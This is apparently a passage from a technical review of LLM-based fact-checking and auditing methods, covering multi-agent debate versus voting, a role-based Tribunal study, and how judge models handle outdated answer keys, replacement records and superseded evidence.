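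The figure for evidence is unsurprising given how the agents produce and check it. The prompt tells the Inquirer to quote Wikipedia word for word, but the procedure doesn't supply any Wikipedia text, so GPT-4o writes the passages from memory. The Quality Inspector then checks them, first with a rough search and then with GPT-4o's own knowledge.

In a final comparison, the fact-checkers rated 150 samples each from FACT-AUDIT, Pinocchio and LLMFake (a set of machine-written misinformation) on a scale from 1 to 3. FACT-AUDIT scored highest on diversity (2.62, against 1.94 for Pinocchio and 2.17 for LLMFake) and on topic coverage. The three scored nearly the same on fairness and suitability. The ratings support the claim that agents can write a varied test, but they don't measure whether its facts are current.

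### New cases about old facts

Lin and colleagues call their evaluation dynamic. Its test cases change from one audit to the next, but the facts behind them come from GPT-4o's fixed training data. They acknowledge as a limitation that the controlling model has little ability to take in new information, and they plan to add retrieval.

Adaptation can make this problem worse. Suppose the Inquirer writes the claim that Vietnam has 63 provinces, and the reference answer calls it factual. A newer target model, trained on data that includes the 2025 reform, correctly rejects the claim, so the Evaluator gives it a 3 or less. The Prober then treats the low grade as a sign of weakness and writes more cases like it. If these also get low grades, the Appraiser may add a whole scenario on administrative geography. In a fixed benchmark, the same outdated answer would affect the model's score on only one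 question.

The rough Wikipedia check might catch some of these errors, but it applies only to cases with attached evidence. In the claim mode, GPT-4o is the only check on the answer. The Prober also has to write cases that a language model can solve, which in practice limits the test to questions that GPT-4o answers confidently, whether or not it is right.

### Successors that search

In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce FactArena, a follow-up from the same first author. Each of the 16 models tested splits a claim into parts, receives the title and snippet of the top Google result, and writes out the evidence and a verdict. Judge models from four families compare this work in pairs, using Wikipedia evidence as a reference, and no model may judge its own responses.

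FactArena partly fixes the ranking problem by giving both models in each pair the same claim. It also adapts to the whole group of models. If all of them get a claim right, an agent reverses its meaning, and if they all get the reversed version right too, the agent writes harder variants. The agent reversed 85 of the 400 starting claims, and average accuracy on them fell from 100% to 68%. Some of that drop was inevitable, because the procedure had selected these claims for their perfect scores.

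Harder claims can also have less accurate labels. One starting claim is that the goalkeeper Kasper Schmeichel's father was voted the world's best goalkeeper in 1992 and 1993, which is true. The reversed version, that his father never received the award, is false. In the harder variant, his father did win in both years, "yet debates persist" about whether they were the peak of his career. FactArena still labels this false, although the agent has restored the true fact and added an opinion. OpenAI's o3 accepted the claim and lost the comparison to GPT-4o, which rejected it.

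The judges' preferences do not closely match correct verdicts either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 66.5%, but ranked fourth overall. DeepSeek-R1 ranked second overall with an accuracy of 55.1%. On a sample of 100 comparisons, the panel of judges agreed with human experts 75% of the time.

FactArena's answer key can be out of date even though target models can search Google. Its starting claims come from the datasets HOVER (2020) and FEVEROUS (2021), and Lin and colleagues leave temporal information to future work. If a label has expired, a model that finds the new fact could lose for reporting it.

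Taking the facts from a recent outside source avoids this, at least at first. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) does so by writing questions from sentences with citations in recent Wikipedia articles and checking that the cited pages support them. Human reviewers approved 94.5% of 200 questions and found only one invalid answer. But *IRB* does not adapt to the target model, and some questions contain phrases such as "9 months ago", which are correct only for the date of the Wikipedia copy.

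*BlindToChange* (2026) uses recent facts and adapts its questions to each agent in a simple way. Its pipeline collected 2,829 changes from February to June 2026 and wrote questions asking for recommendations that depend on them. It keeps a question for a given agent only if the agent gives the outdated recommendation all three times it is asked with search turned off. The test then measures whether the agent searches when the question doesn't mention a change. As in FACT-AUDIT, each agent gets a different set of questions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

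## Using several agents to reach a verdict

Most of the checking tools described so far use one model to judge each claim. FACT-AUDIT has several agents, but they mainly work together to write a test. Other auditors have several agents discuss whether a claim is true. Many use *multi-agent debate*, a method Du and colleagues proposed in 2023. Copies of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own. A majority vote usually decides the final answer.

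Instead of running a debate, an auditor can ask one judge the same question several times and take the most common answer. A debate justifies its extra complexity only if it beats this vote when both use the same amount of compute.

### A jury with roles: MAD-Fact

Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the agents in *MAD-Fact* courtroom titles:

1. The clerk splits the target model's answer into claims and leaves out anything uncheckable.
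2. Three jurors take turns assessing each claim. Each has a role, such as "Critic" or "News Author", and can run a search if it is not confident. The jurors share their search results and can read what earlier speakers wrote.
3. In a second round, the jurors respond to one another and can change their verdicts.
4. The judge takes the majority verdict.

MAD-Fact also weights claims by importance. Three strong models answer the same question, and a claim gets a weight of 4 if all three mention it, 3 if two do and 2 if only one does. Suppose an answer makes three claims with weights of 4, 3 and 2, and one of them is false. Ordinary precision is 67% whichever claim is false. Weighted precision is 56% (5/9) if the false claim has the highest weight and 78% (7/9) if it has the lowest.

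The weights measure what models tend to mention, and the procedure doesn't check whether those claims are true. If a fact changed after all three models' training cutoffs, the outdated version could get the top weight. The weighted scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, but judging by the reported p-value, the comparison seems to have covered only nine models. With so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Ning and colleagues don't report the correlation for unweighted scores, so the result doesn't show that weighting helps.

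The MAD-Fact researchers tested the jury's verdicts on 1,315 claims from five datasets and compared MAD-Fact with SAFE and FIRE, which each use a single model. For each dataset, they computed F1, which combines precision and recall, separately for true and false claims, giving ten comparisons. With GPT-4o-mini, MAD-Fact had the best score in eight, including two ties. Both losses were on Factcheck-Bench, the largest dataset. With GPT-4o, the same version of MAD-Fact came first in six.

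The baselines did not have the same computing budget as the jury. Three jurors who each speak twice produce six statements per claim, whereas FIRE's single model stops as soon as it is confident. Ning and colleagues acknowledge the extra computation, but they did not test a vote that used as much.

Removing search alone lowered F1 on false claims by 16 and 19 points on two datasets. Removing only the second round lowered it by 9 and 6 points, and removing only the roles lowered it by 1 point. The second round seems useful, but removing it also halves the number of statements. A fairer test would compare the full debate with a vote among six jurors who never see each other's answers.

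### Debaters with different sources: Tool-MAD

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026) built *Tool-MAD* around two debaters. One retrieves passages from a stored collection of Wikipedia articles, and the other searches the live web.

1. Each debater writes a query, retrieves three documents and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. The system scores how well the documents support each response and how directly the response addresses the claim.
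3. If the debaters agree and the scores are high enough, the process ends.
4. Otherwise, each debater reads the other's answer, writes a new query, retrieves more documents and answers again.
5. If three rounds don't produce an acceptable agreement, a judge model reads the whole debate and the scores, then gives the verdict.

The team tested 200 claims from each of four datasets: FEVER, FEVEROUS, FAVIQ and AVeriTeC. The table shows average accuracy with GPT-4o-mini.

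| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 47.0% |
| One agent with retrieval | 44.0% |
| Debate without retrieval (MAD) | 52.9% |
| Debate with evidence retrieved once, at the start (MADKE) | 68.0% |
| Tool-MAD, both debaters using Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| Tool-MAD, both debaters using web search | 62.9% |
| Tool-MAD, one debater using each | 71.0% |

Tool-MAD's lead over MADKE is only three points, and its accuracy on each dataset has a margin of error of about six points. With Llama-3.3-70B, the lead was 17.5 points. Tool-MAD's lead over the single agent is less impressive, because that agent did worse than the same model without retrieval. Jeong and colleagues did not match the methods' compute or include a vote as a comparison.

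The most informative comparison is between the three versions of Tool-MAD, which follow the same procedure and should cost about the same to run. Giving the debaters different sources raised accuracy by about eight points. This is good evidence for using more than one source, but it doesn't show that the debate is necessary, because the study did not test a single judge that reads both sets of documents. Writing new queries in each round added less, between 0 and 2.5 points, or at most five claims out of 200.

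### The case for several agents

Jeong and colleagues argue that relying on one kind of search misses some evidence. Web search covers recent events, while a curated collection is better for settled facts. This difference matters when facts change. In a case about the Fort Myers Police Department, the debater using web search found that the police chief had recently died, which contradicted the claim, but the dataset still labeled the claim "supported".

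Another argument is that agents can challenge each other's errors. Ning and colleagues worry that if one model does all the checking, nothing will catch its systematic mistakes. In one of their examples, all three jurors first rejected the true claim that the MMR and chickenpox vaccines contain live, weakened viruses, because they objected to its wording. One juror then reconsidered and persuaded the others, so a vote on the first answers would have been wrong. In another example, two jurors corrected a third about where the Pilgrims first landed, but a vote would have sufficed because the majority was right from the start.

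Debate also leaves a record that people can inspect. Professional fact-checkers want an automated explanation to identify the evidence and what is missing, according to research summarized by Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* A vote alone provides no such explanation. However, as Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Confident Liar*, researchers usually score only a debate's final answer, so there is less evidence about the quality of the record.

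### How much of the gain comes from voting

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debates among five agents with a vote on the agents' first answers. On seven benchmarks, the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of debate and 76.9% with the vote. The vote's lead came from the arithmetic benchmark, and the two methods were nearly tied on the other six. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vote averaged 72.4% and debate 69.9%. The debates started with the same five answers and added at least two rounds, so they took more computation without doing better.

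Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose an agent's belief works like a tally, with *a* of its *n* marks for the correct answer. It then sees *m* answers from its peers, *c* of them correct, and adds them to the tally. Its new belief in the correct answer is (a + c)/(n + m). If the peers are as likely to be right as the agent is, then *c* is on average m × a/n, and the new belief is on average:

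(a + m × a/n) / (n + m) = a/n

The average belief has not changed. An agent with 6 of its 10 marks for the correct answer will typically see three correct answers out of five, giving it 9 of 15, which is still 60%. Mathematicians call a process with this property a *martingale*.

The proof assumes that agents count answers without weighing the reasons for them. If good arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, debate can help. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) found some sign of this among 23 open-weight models (ones that anyone can download). Agents changed wrong answers to right ones about twice as often as the reverse. But an agent can improve its answer just by copying the majority, which achieves no more than a vote would.

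Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three agents with a vote on nine separate answers, so both methods generated nine answers. On average across four tasks, a single agent scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the vote, mostly because agents had to reread one another's answers. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange.

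The evidence is mixed. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate slightly beat voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Technical faults can also make debate look worse than it is. In the tests by Ferreira and colleagues, some transcripts were too long for the models to handle, so agents returned empty answers. Fixing this reduced debate's deficit in one comparison from 1.8 points to almost nothing.

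Majority voting also has limits, because the minority is sometimes right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studied debates among models from three companies, which ended in a two-to-one split 39.1% of the time. Majority voting was 74.3% accurate. A method that always recognized when the minority was right would have reached 84.3%.

### Shared errors and conformity

A vote or debate can correct only mistakes that the agents don't share. Five copies of a model trained before 2023 may all answer that China has the most people, and debating will not give them newer data. Using different models may not help much either. In a study of 71 models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Pavlíček and colleagues, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

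Agents also tend to adopt the answers they see. When Ning and colleagues used models from three developers as jurors, the jurors misled each other more often and the results were slightly worse. Another version of MAD-Fact ended the debate once the jurors agreed, which sometimes made an early mistake the final verdict.

Giving agents different personas works less well than using different models. Ferreira and colleagues found that three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4–7 points on the three tasks with room for improvement. More varied personas did less harm, but debates generally still went better without personas. Teams of different models did better in debate than their members did alone, but a vote among those models beat their debates by about one point.

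### A controlled comparison: the Tribunal study

A November 2026 study by Pavlíček and colleagues tests these ideas on fact-checking. It compares three ways to apply more computation to a claim: using a larger model, asking the same model five times, and dividing the work among several roles in a system called a Tribunal.

Every method received the same evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims, and none could search. Each claim usually had eight passages. Some were answers that human annotators had written about that claim, and the rest came from other claims. The correct verdict was "supported" for 105 claims, "refuted" for 105, "not enough information" for 45 and "conflicting evidence" for 45.

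The Tribunal works as follows:

1. An Advocate looks for the strongest case that the evidence supports, and a Challenger looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. Each proposes findings for or against the claim, with exact quotations. Neither sees the other's work.
2. A conventional program checks that each quotation appears word for word in the passage it cites, and drops any that don't.
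3. A reviewer (the "Auditor" in the study) reads the quotations without knowing who proposed them or what they are supposed to show. It decides whether they establish that the claim is true, that it is false, or neither.
4. The program accepts a finding only if the reviewer's reading matches the proposer's and the finding passes several other rules.
5. If the accepted findings all point the same way, the program returns "supported" or "refuted". If they point both ways it returns "conflicting evidence", and if there are none it abstains.

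A final role writes an explanation but cannot change the verdict. The table gives the main results. In it, 9B and 27B are versions of Qwen 3.5 with about 9 and 27 billion parameters. If the Tribunal abstains, its answer counts as "not enough information".

| Method | Correct (of 300) | Tokens per claim | Seconds per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B judge | 186 | 3,754 | 46 |
| 27B judge | 156 | 3,824 | 123 |
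| Vote of five, 9B | 196 | 18,678 | 192 |
| Tribunal, 9B in every role | 164 | 17,244 | 111 |
| 9B judge, replaced by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 | 157 |

The larger judge did worse because it answered "not enough information" more often, for 151 claims against 93 for the smaller judge. For example, one claim named two men who went to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, in line with the dataset's label, while the 27B judge answered "not enough information". When the larger judge did decide, it was right slightly more often (81%, against 75%).

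This is weak evidence against larger models in general, because Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompts with the 9B model, ran compressed versions of all the models, and turned off step-by-step reasoning.

The vote was right on 65% of the 300 claims, 3.3 points more than the single judge. If five readings were each right 62% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right on about 72%. The actual five readings all agreed on 200 of the claims.

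Used alone, the Tribunal scored 10.7 points lower than the vote at a similar cost. When it gave a verdict, it was correct 78% of the time, but it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single judge had gotten right. In practice, the Tribunal also couldn't return "conflicting evidence", because the reviewer almost never accepted findings on both sides. This limited its possible score to about 255.

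Some abstentions came from rigid rules. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP, and three passages gave figures between 8.2% and 10.9%. The Advocate, the Challenger and the reviewer all considered the claim refuted. But the program required a claim to state the period for any numerical comparison. This claim gave no date, so the Tribunal abstained. Adding an as-of date to each claim beforehand might prevent some of these failures.

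Combining the methods worked better. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it reached one, and the 9B judge's answer otherwise, raised the total to 195. This fixed 16 of the judge's answers but made seven correct ones wrong. The overall gain was about the same as the vote's and could be due to chance.

### The role that mattered

Pavlíček and colleagues also tried different models in different roles. The table shows the number of correct verdicts for four of the six combinations. Across all six, the number ranged from 153 to 164.

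| | 9B reviewer | 27B reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 9B proposers | 164 | 153 |
| 27B proposers | 161 | 156 |

The differences between these totals could be due to chance, but the choice of reviewer clearly affected which claims the Tribunal got right. Changing the reviewer affected 19–20% of claims, compared with 8–10% for changing the proposers, which is about the same as the effect of shuffling the passages for the 9B judge. Even Nemotron, by far the weakest judge in the study, did no visible harm as the Challenger.

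This is because proposers can only submit quotations, and the verdict depends on how the reviewer interprets them. With the same 9B proposers, 106 findings supporting claims were accepted with the 9B reviewer, but only 68 with the 27B reviewer. The Tribunal therefore behaves much like a second judge with the reviewer's tendencies.

Using a reviewer from another developer did not make the Tribunal's errors more independent. The mistakes of the 27B Qwen judge and Google's Gemma 4 31B were more alike than those of the two sizes of Qwen. Comparing models' errors on a sample of claims is therefore a better way to find a reviewer that complements a judge than choosing one from a different developer.

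### When the evidence is missing

In a separate test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages from other claims, so the right response was usually to abstain. The 9B judge still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B judge on 21. The Tribunal gave a verdict on 38 with the 9B model in every role, and on 25 with the 27B reviewer. Most of these verdicts matched the dataset's labels, so some passages may have been relevant by accident, or the models may have used knowledge from their training.

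The quotation check does not prevent this kind of mistake. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. The Tribunal refuted it by quoting a passage from a news story about "a prank website called React 365". The program could not detect the error because the quotation was genuine, though a person reading the record could see that it had nothing to do with the claim.

### Comparing with a vote at equal cost

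The Tribunal study does not test whether agents benefit from finding different or newer sources, because every agent saw the same fixed passages. It used four open-weight models and ran each method once. An earlier test by the same team let the Tribunal search an archive of web pages. On 100 new claims, the Tribunal got 36 right and a single judge got 39, although the Tribunal used about 24 times as many tokens. Both did poorly, since answering "refuted" every time would have scored 60. All of the Tribunal's agents searched the same archive, so this test doesn't settle the question either. Tool-MAD's eight-point gain from mixing sources is more relevant, but it was not compared with a vote using the same amount of compute.

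Before adopting a multi-agent design, an auditor's developers should compare it with a vote given the same budget. For the Tribunal that could search, that would be a vote of about 24 readings. The budget should include searches as well as tokens, and the voters need access to the same sources as the agents. Otherwise, developers may credit the debate with a correction that came from a newer web page. The test also needs enough claims. Even with 300, most comparisons in the Tribunal study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about four to eight points.

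The comparison should also include a single judge, because a vote does not always help. In another of the team's earlier tests, a vote of eight got 48 of 100 claims right, while a single reading got 50. If the multi-agent design does not beat both the vote and the single judge, the cheaper method is the better choice unless people need the record of quotations. If they do, someone should check a sample of the records to see whether the quotations support the verdicts.

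## When the auditor's own knowledge or records are out of date

Adding agents to an auditor doesn't help if they all rely on the same outdated information, whether it comes from the judge's training data, a database the auditor consults or the pages it retrieves. Some judges ignore a current answer key because it contradicts their training data, while others accept almost any record or document they receive. An instruction that corrects one tendency can therefore make the other worse.

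### Judges that overrule the answer key

When an auditor has an answer key, the judge only has to decide whether the target model's answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges still do this when the key contradicts their own knowledge. They took 1,000 questions each from Natural Questions, PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (science questions), plus 452 from FreshQA, and replaced each reference answer with a false one. For each question they also prepared two one-sentence answers, one matching the original reference and the other matching the false one.

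Thirteen judges graded both answers against both references. A judge that follows instructions accepts answers that match the reference in the prompt and rejects all others, regardless of its own knowledge.

The team made the swaps in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset. For a question about a goalkeeper, this replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. For a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, which for the same question was the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann. The table shows how accuracy on FreshQA changed for five of the judges.

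| Judge | Random swaps | Plausible swaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.1% → 64.3% | 98.0% → 89.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.5% → 70.3% | 98.8% → 97.4% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.1% → 69.7% | 98.9% → 97.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 97.7% → 93.9% | 98.8% → 98.9% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.1% | 100.0% → 99.7% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, so 64.3% is poor. GPT-4o mostly erred by rejecting answers that matched the key. With random swaps, it accepted only 34.6% of those answers, though it correctly rejected 94.0% of the ones that didn't match. In an audit with a current key and an outdated judge, such errors penalize target models for being up to date.

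The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B mostly made the opposite mistake. It accepted 97.8% of the matching answers, but also accepted 11.1% of the answers that gave the original fact and contradicted the key. A judge like this would credit outdated answers.

Lee and colleagues have good evidence that the judges' own knowledge causes the errors. In one version of the test, they took questions that a judge had answered differently from the key and used the judge's answer as the reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the grading instructions. In another, they replaced people's names with very famous or very obscure ones. The famous names caused larger drops, perhaps because the judges knew more that contradicted them.

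The judges also had less trouble with fast-changing facts than with facts that never change. Lee and colleagues suggest that models have weaker beliefs about things that change often. The risk is probably greater for facts that stay the same for decades and then change, such as the most populous country, than for facts like the latest prizewinner, because a judge may be as confident in the old answer as in a fact that never changes.

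Changing the prompt helped GPT-4o only partly. With the original prompt, its accuracy on FreshQA fell by 32.8 points with random swaps and 8.4 with plausible ones. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced these drops to 21.5 and 7.4 points. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop for plausible swaps to 2.1 points but increased the drop for random swaps to 35.0. On SciQ, random swaps lowered its accuracy by 66.2 points with step-by-step reasoning and 48.7 without.

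The researchers then read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. In all of them, the judge used its own knowledge to overrule the reference answer. In one case, the reference had been swapped to name Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The judge reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked the answer matching the reference as incorrect.

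### How closely the swaps resemble real updates

Few real updates look like random swaps. A new minister is usually another politician, and a new Olympic host is another place with mountains or stadiums. Plausible swaps are more like real updates, so GPT-4o's 8-point drop on them is probably a better guide to how it handles real updates than its 33-point drop on random swaps.

Even plausible swaps differ from real updates in ways that could change the size of the effect. Lee and colleagues kept only swaps that all thirteen judges marked wrong. In a real benchmark, many of the updates will already be in the judge's training data, which should make the average effect smaller. But if a new officeholder's name is absent from that data, the judge might be less likely to accept it than a familiar alternative.

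*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compares an automated judge's scores with a legal expert's on 192 answers to 48 questions about real statutes. The two agreed most on amendments made after the training cutoff (a kappa of 0.821) and least on questions about the law before an amendment (0.696). The order would be reversed if unfamiliar new law were the main difficulty, but with so few questions of each type, the difference may be noise.

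Judges that work without an answer key have more trouble with new facts. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) asked language models to spot invented or inaccurate references in bibliographies. Most models too often flagged genuine papers published after the models' training cutoff. Reminding a model of its cutoff reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to decide. Declining is better than a false alarm, but someone still has to look up the paper.

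### Whether reasoning models have solved the problem

Strong reasoning models seem to have largely solved this problem when the task is to compare a short answer with a key. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets with either kind of swap. On FreshQA, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 3.8 points with random swaps, while the non-reasoning version, which is the same size, lost 28.4. Size alone didn't help, since the non-reasoning Qwen-3-4B lost 23.2 points, less than the non-reasoning Qwen-3-30B.

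Small reasoning models can still fail badly. With random swaps on SciQ, the reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B fell from 98.3% to 58.3%. It accepted the original scientific answer about three-quarters of the time, even though the answer key contradicted it.

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) are more pessimistic and suggest, based on results from GPT-5.2, that stronger models may make the problem worse. They told the model to answer questions using only a supplied passage. Its accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its beliefs than when the passage agreed with them.

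But the claim about stronger judges is an inference from that experiment, in which GPT-5.2 answered questions rather than graded answers. The team's only check on judging used GPT-4o and 50 examples. GPT-4o agreed with the human annotators less (kappa of 0.79) than they agreed with each other (0.90).

Another of their results suggests the opposite. When the team told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer from memory, a plausible passage that contradicted its beliefs reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. The model relied too much on the supplied text, a tendency that would help a judge with a plausible and current key. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence, but many auditors use small, cheap judges, which need to be tested separately.

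### Judges that trust an incomplete record

When a target model cites a law or a technical standard, the auditor may need to check that the document is still in force. The auditor can look this up in a record of which document replaced which, but real records have gaps. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* tests how LLM judges handle such gaps, using 48 replacements among RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards.

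One of these is the standard for sending email, where RFC 5321 replaced RFC 2821 in 2008. Each replacement gives rise to four test answers (the years here are only illustrative):

- The *fault* cites RFC 2821 for 2015, which is wrong.
- The *control* cites RFC 5321 for 2015, which is right.
- The *date control* cites RFC 2821 for 2005. This is also right, because its replacement did not exist yet.
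- The *decoy* comes from a different pair of documents, in which the newer one changes only part of the older one. The older one still applies, so an answer that cites it is right.

A judge that takes the shortcut of objecting to anything old will fail the date controls, and one that objects whenever a newer document exists will fail the decoys.

In every main version of the test, the judge saw both documents' titles, dates and abstracts, without any sentence that mentioned the replacement. Most versions added a line from the record. The researchers counted a fault as caught only if the judge identified the cited document as replaced.

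With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A simple program that looks up the document in the record would catch all of them, so an auditor learns little about the judges from this result.

The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so for those 24 faults it listed the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 each judge caught.

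| Judge | Texts only | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record as an unverified note | Record with a warning about gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the record than without it, although they could still read both texts. In 75 of the 77 misses in the "in force" column, the judge raised no objection of any kind. Gemini passed an answer that cited RFC 1142 as current, even though one of the newer documents was titled "Reclassification of RFC 1142 to Historic".

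Wording the gap as "no replacement recorded", which is literally true, did not help much. A judge can therefore go wrong because of an omission, even if the record contains no false statement.

The result held when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements, though 12 of the 24 faults were the same in both runs. Gemini's catches fell from 22 to 4, GPT-5.5's from 24 to 10, Claude's from 19 to 12 and Gemma's from 17 to 0. The ranking of the judges is less certain. In a smaller pilot with different deletions, Claude still caught 10 of the 11 faults it had caught from the texts alone.

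The judges had reason to trust the record, since the prompt presented it as the result of an official-looking lookup and gave no hint of gaps. The record also prevented some mistakes. From the texts alone, the judges each wrongly flagged between 6 and 9 of the 48 decoys. With the record, which was correct about the decoys, three judges flagged none and Claude flagged 4.

### What the warning restored

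Telling the judges that the record was incomplete led Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude to again catch most of the errors they had stopped catching. Labeling the record as an unverified note from an automated tool worked about as well for GPT-5.5 and Claude. Neither change helped Gemma much.

The warning also brought back the false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged 8 decoys and Gemini flagged 6, the same numbers as when they had only the texts. The warning seems to have made the judges ignore the record and rely on the texts. If they had weighed the two sources case by case, they would have had no new reason to flag the decoys.

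When judges had only the texts, every decoy they flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document. They also missed more replacements when the titles clearly differed. Of 15 such replacements, GPT-5.5 caught 13, Gemini 11, Claude 7 and Gemma 2. Contract amendments often look nothing like the original, so a judge that does well on internet standards may do worse on contracts. Some of the flagged decoys are debatable. RFC 8210, for example, defines a new version of the protocol in RFC 6810, so a reader could reasonably prefer the newer document.

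The judges may also have remembered some replacements. In the pilot, Gemini correctly identified 11 of 24 replaced documents from the citation alone. It could not do this for a standard that changed after its training cutoff, and the changes missing from real records are often recent.

The date controls caused few problems in the main test, but one judge failed most of them in the pilot. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 faults from the texts, comparable to the leading models, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 date controls. It was therefore flagging old documents regardless of the date in the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

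### Retrieved evidence that no longer applies

Search results can also be out of date. Ahmed and colleagues, discussed earlier, examined whether models can tell when a document no longer applies. One of their examples is the *Chevron* doctrine, under which US courts deferred to federal agencies on how to read unclear laws. The Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. A page from 2020 that describes the doctrine is still good evidence of what the law was then, but not of the law in 2025.

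They used 50 such changes and showed each model an old document twice, once with the question dated before the change and once with it dated after. A perfect model would always give the old answer for the earlier date and never for the later one, a gap of 100 percentage points. The table shows the actual gaps.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
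| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Publication dates alone had little effect, even on the large models. This makes sense, because a publication date doesn't show when the content expired. When the prompt included the date the old evidence stopped applying, the large models switched answers almost every time. The smaller models often still failed, although they only had to compare two dates.

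The models generally accepted the documents they were given. When Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the current medical document, the models corrected 97–100% of their earlier wrong answers. The difficulty is deciding which documents to trust.

The size of the effect depends on the field and the prompt. Outdated documents overturned most of GPT-5.5's correct answers in medicine, but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The standard prompt described the old document as the "most current" and told the model to follow it in a conflict. The description alone raised Qwen2.5-7B's failure rate on medical questions from 37% to 61%. A prompt that tells a judge to rely only on the evidence could have a similar effect, though the same kind of instruction made GPT-4o somewhat better at following a current key.

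Asking the model whether a document is outdated is an unreliable safeguard. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. When separate prompts told it to follow the document, it still failed on 35 of 53 questions that it had answered correctly without help.

Ranking search results partly by date helps if the dates are right. In a test with one current and two outdated documents per question, it reduced GPT-4o's failure rate on medical questions from 62.1% to 52.9%, which is still very high. When the dates were incorrect, the ranking never put the current document first.

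These experiments tested models that answer questions, and a judge may behave differently because it also sees the claim it has to check. Sun, Shang and colleagues found that models doing fact-checking often stuck to their own confident mistakes when they saw accurate evidence. The failure rates therefore may not apply to judges, but a judge that follows its evidence faces the same risk from an outdated page.

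### Reducing these errors

The judge needs the as-of date, since otherwise the question is unclear. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) presents a Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims, each labeled as of a stated date that the checker also receives. The answers to 46% of the underlying questions can change. Stating the date shifted the scores of some models but not others, so an auditor can't assume that its judge will use the date.

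When the auditor has validity dates for a fact or document, an ordinary program can compare them with the as-of date and give the judge only the evidence that applies on that date. The judge then does not have to compare dates, which small models often get wrong.

For most web pages, the auditor knows at best when the page was published and what period it describes. Those dates are worth including with the evidence, but they can bias the judge. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges favor responses labeled as recent and rarely mention this in their explanations. An auditor can test for this bias by changing the date on a few pieces of evidence and checking whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't.

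If a record of replacements is complete, a lookup uses less compute than a judge and is at least as accurate. If the record has gaps, it seems better to run the lookup first and then give the judge the remaining cases without the record. In the RFC test, the lookup would catch the 24 faults still in the damaged record. GPT-5.5 caught 23 of the other 24 from the texts alone, so the combined total would be 47, compared with the 33 it caught with the damaged record. For Gemma, the total would rise from 23 to 37. The researchers did not test this combination, and it would bring back the false alarms on decoys.

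Kim and colleagues tested a similar arrangement for bibliographies. Their rule-based checker handled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to GPT-5.1. Together they caught 97.4% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the good ones. When GPT-5.1 instead controlled the process and could call the same checker as a tool, it caught 98.0% but wrongly flagged 47.0%. The first result is probably too favorable because the team developed the checker alongside the benchmark, but the difference in false alarms is very large.

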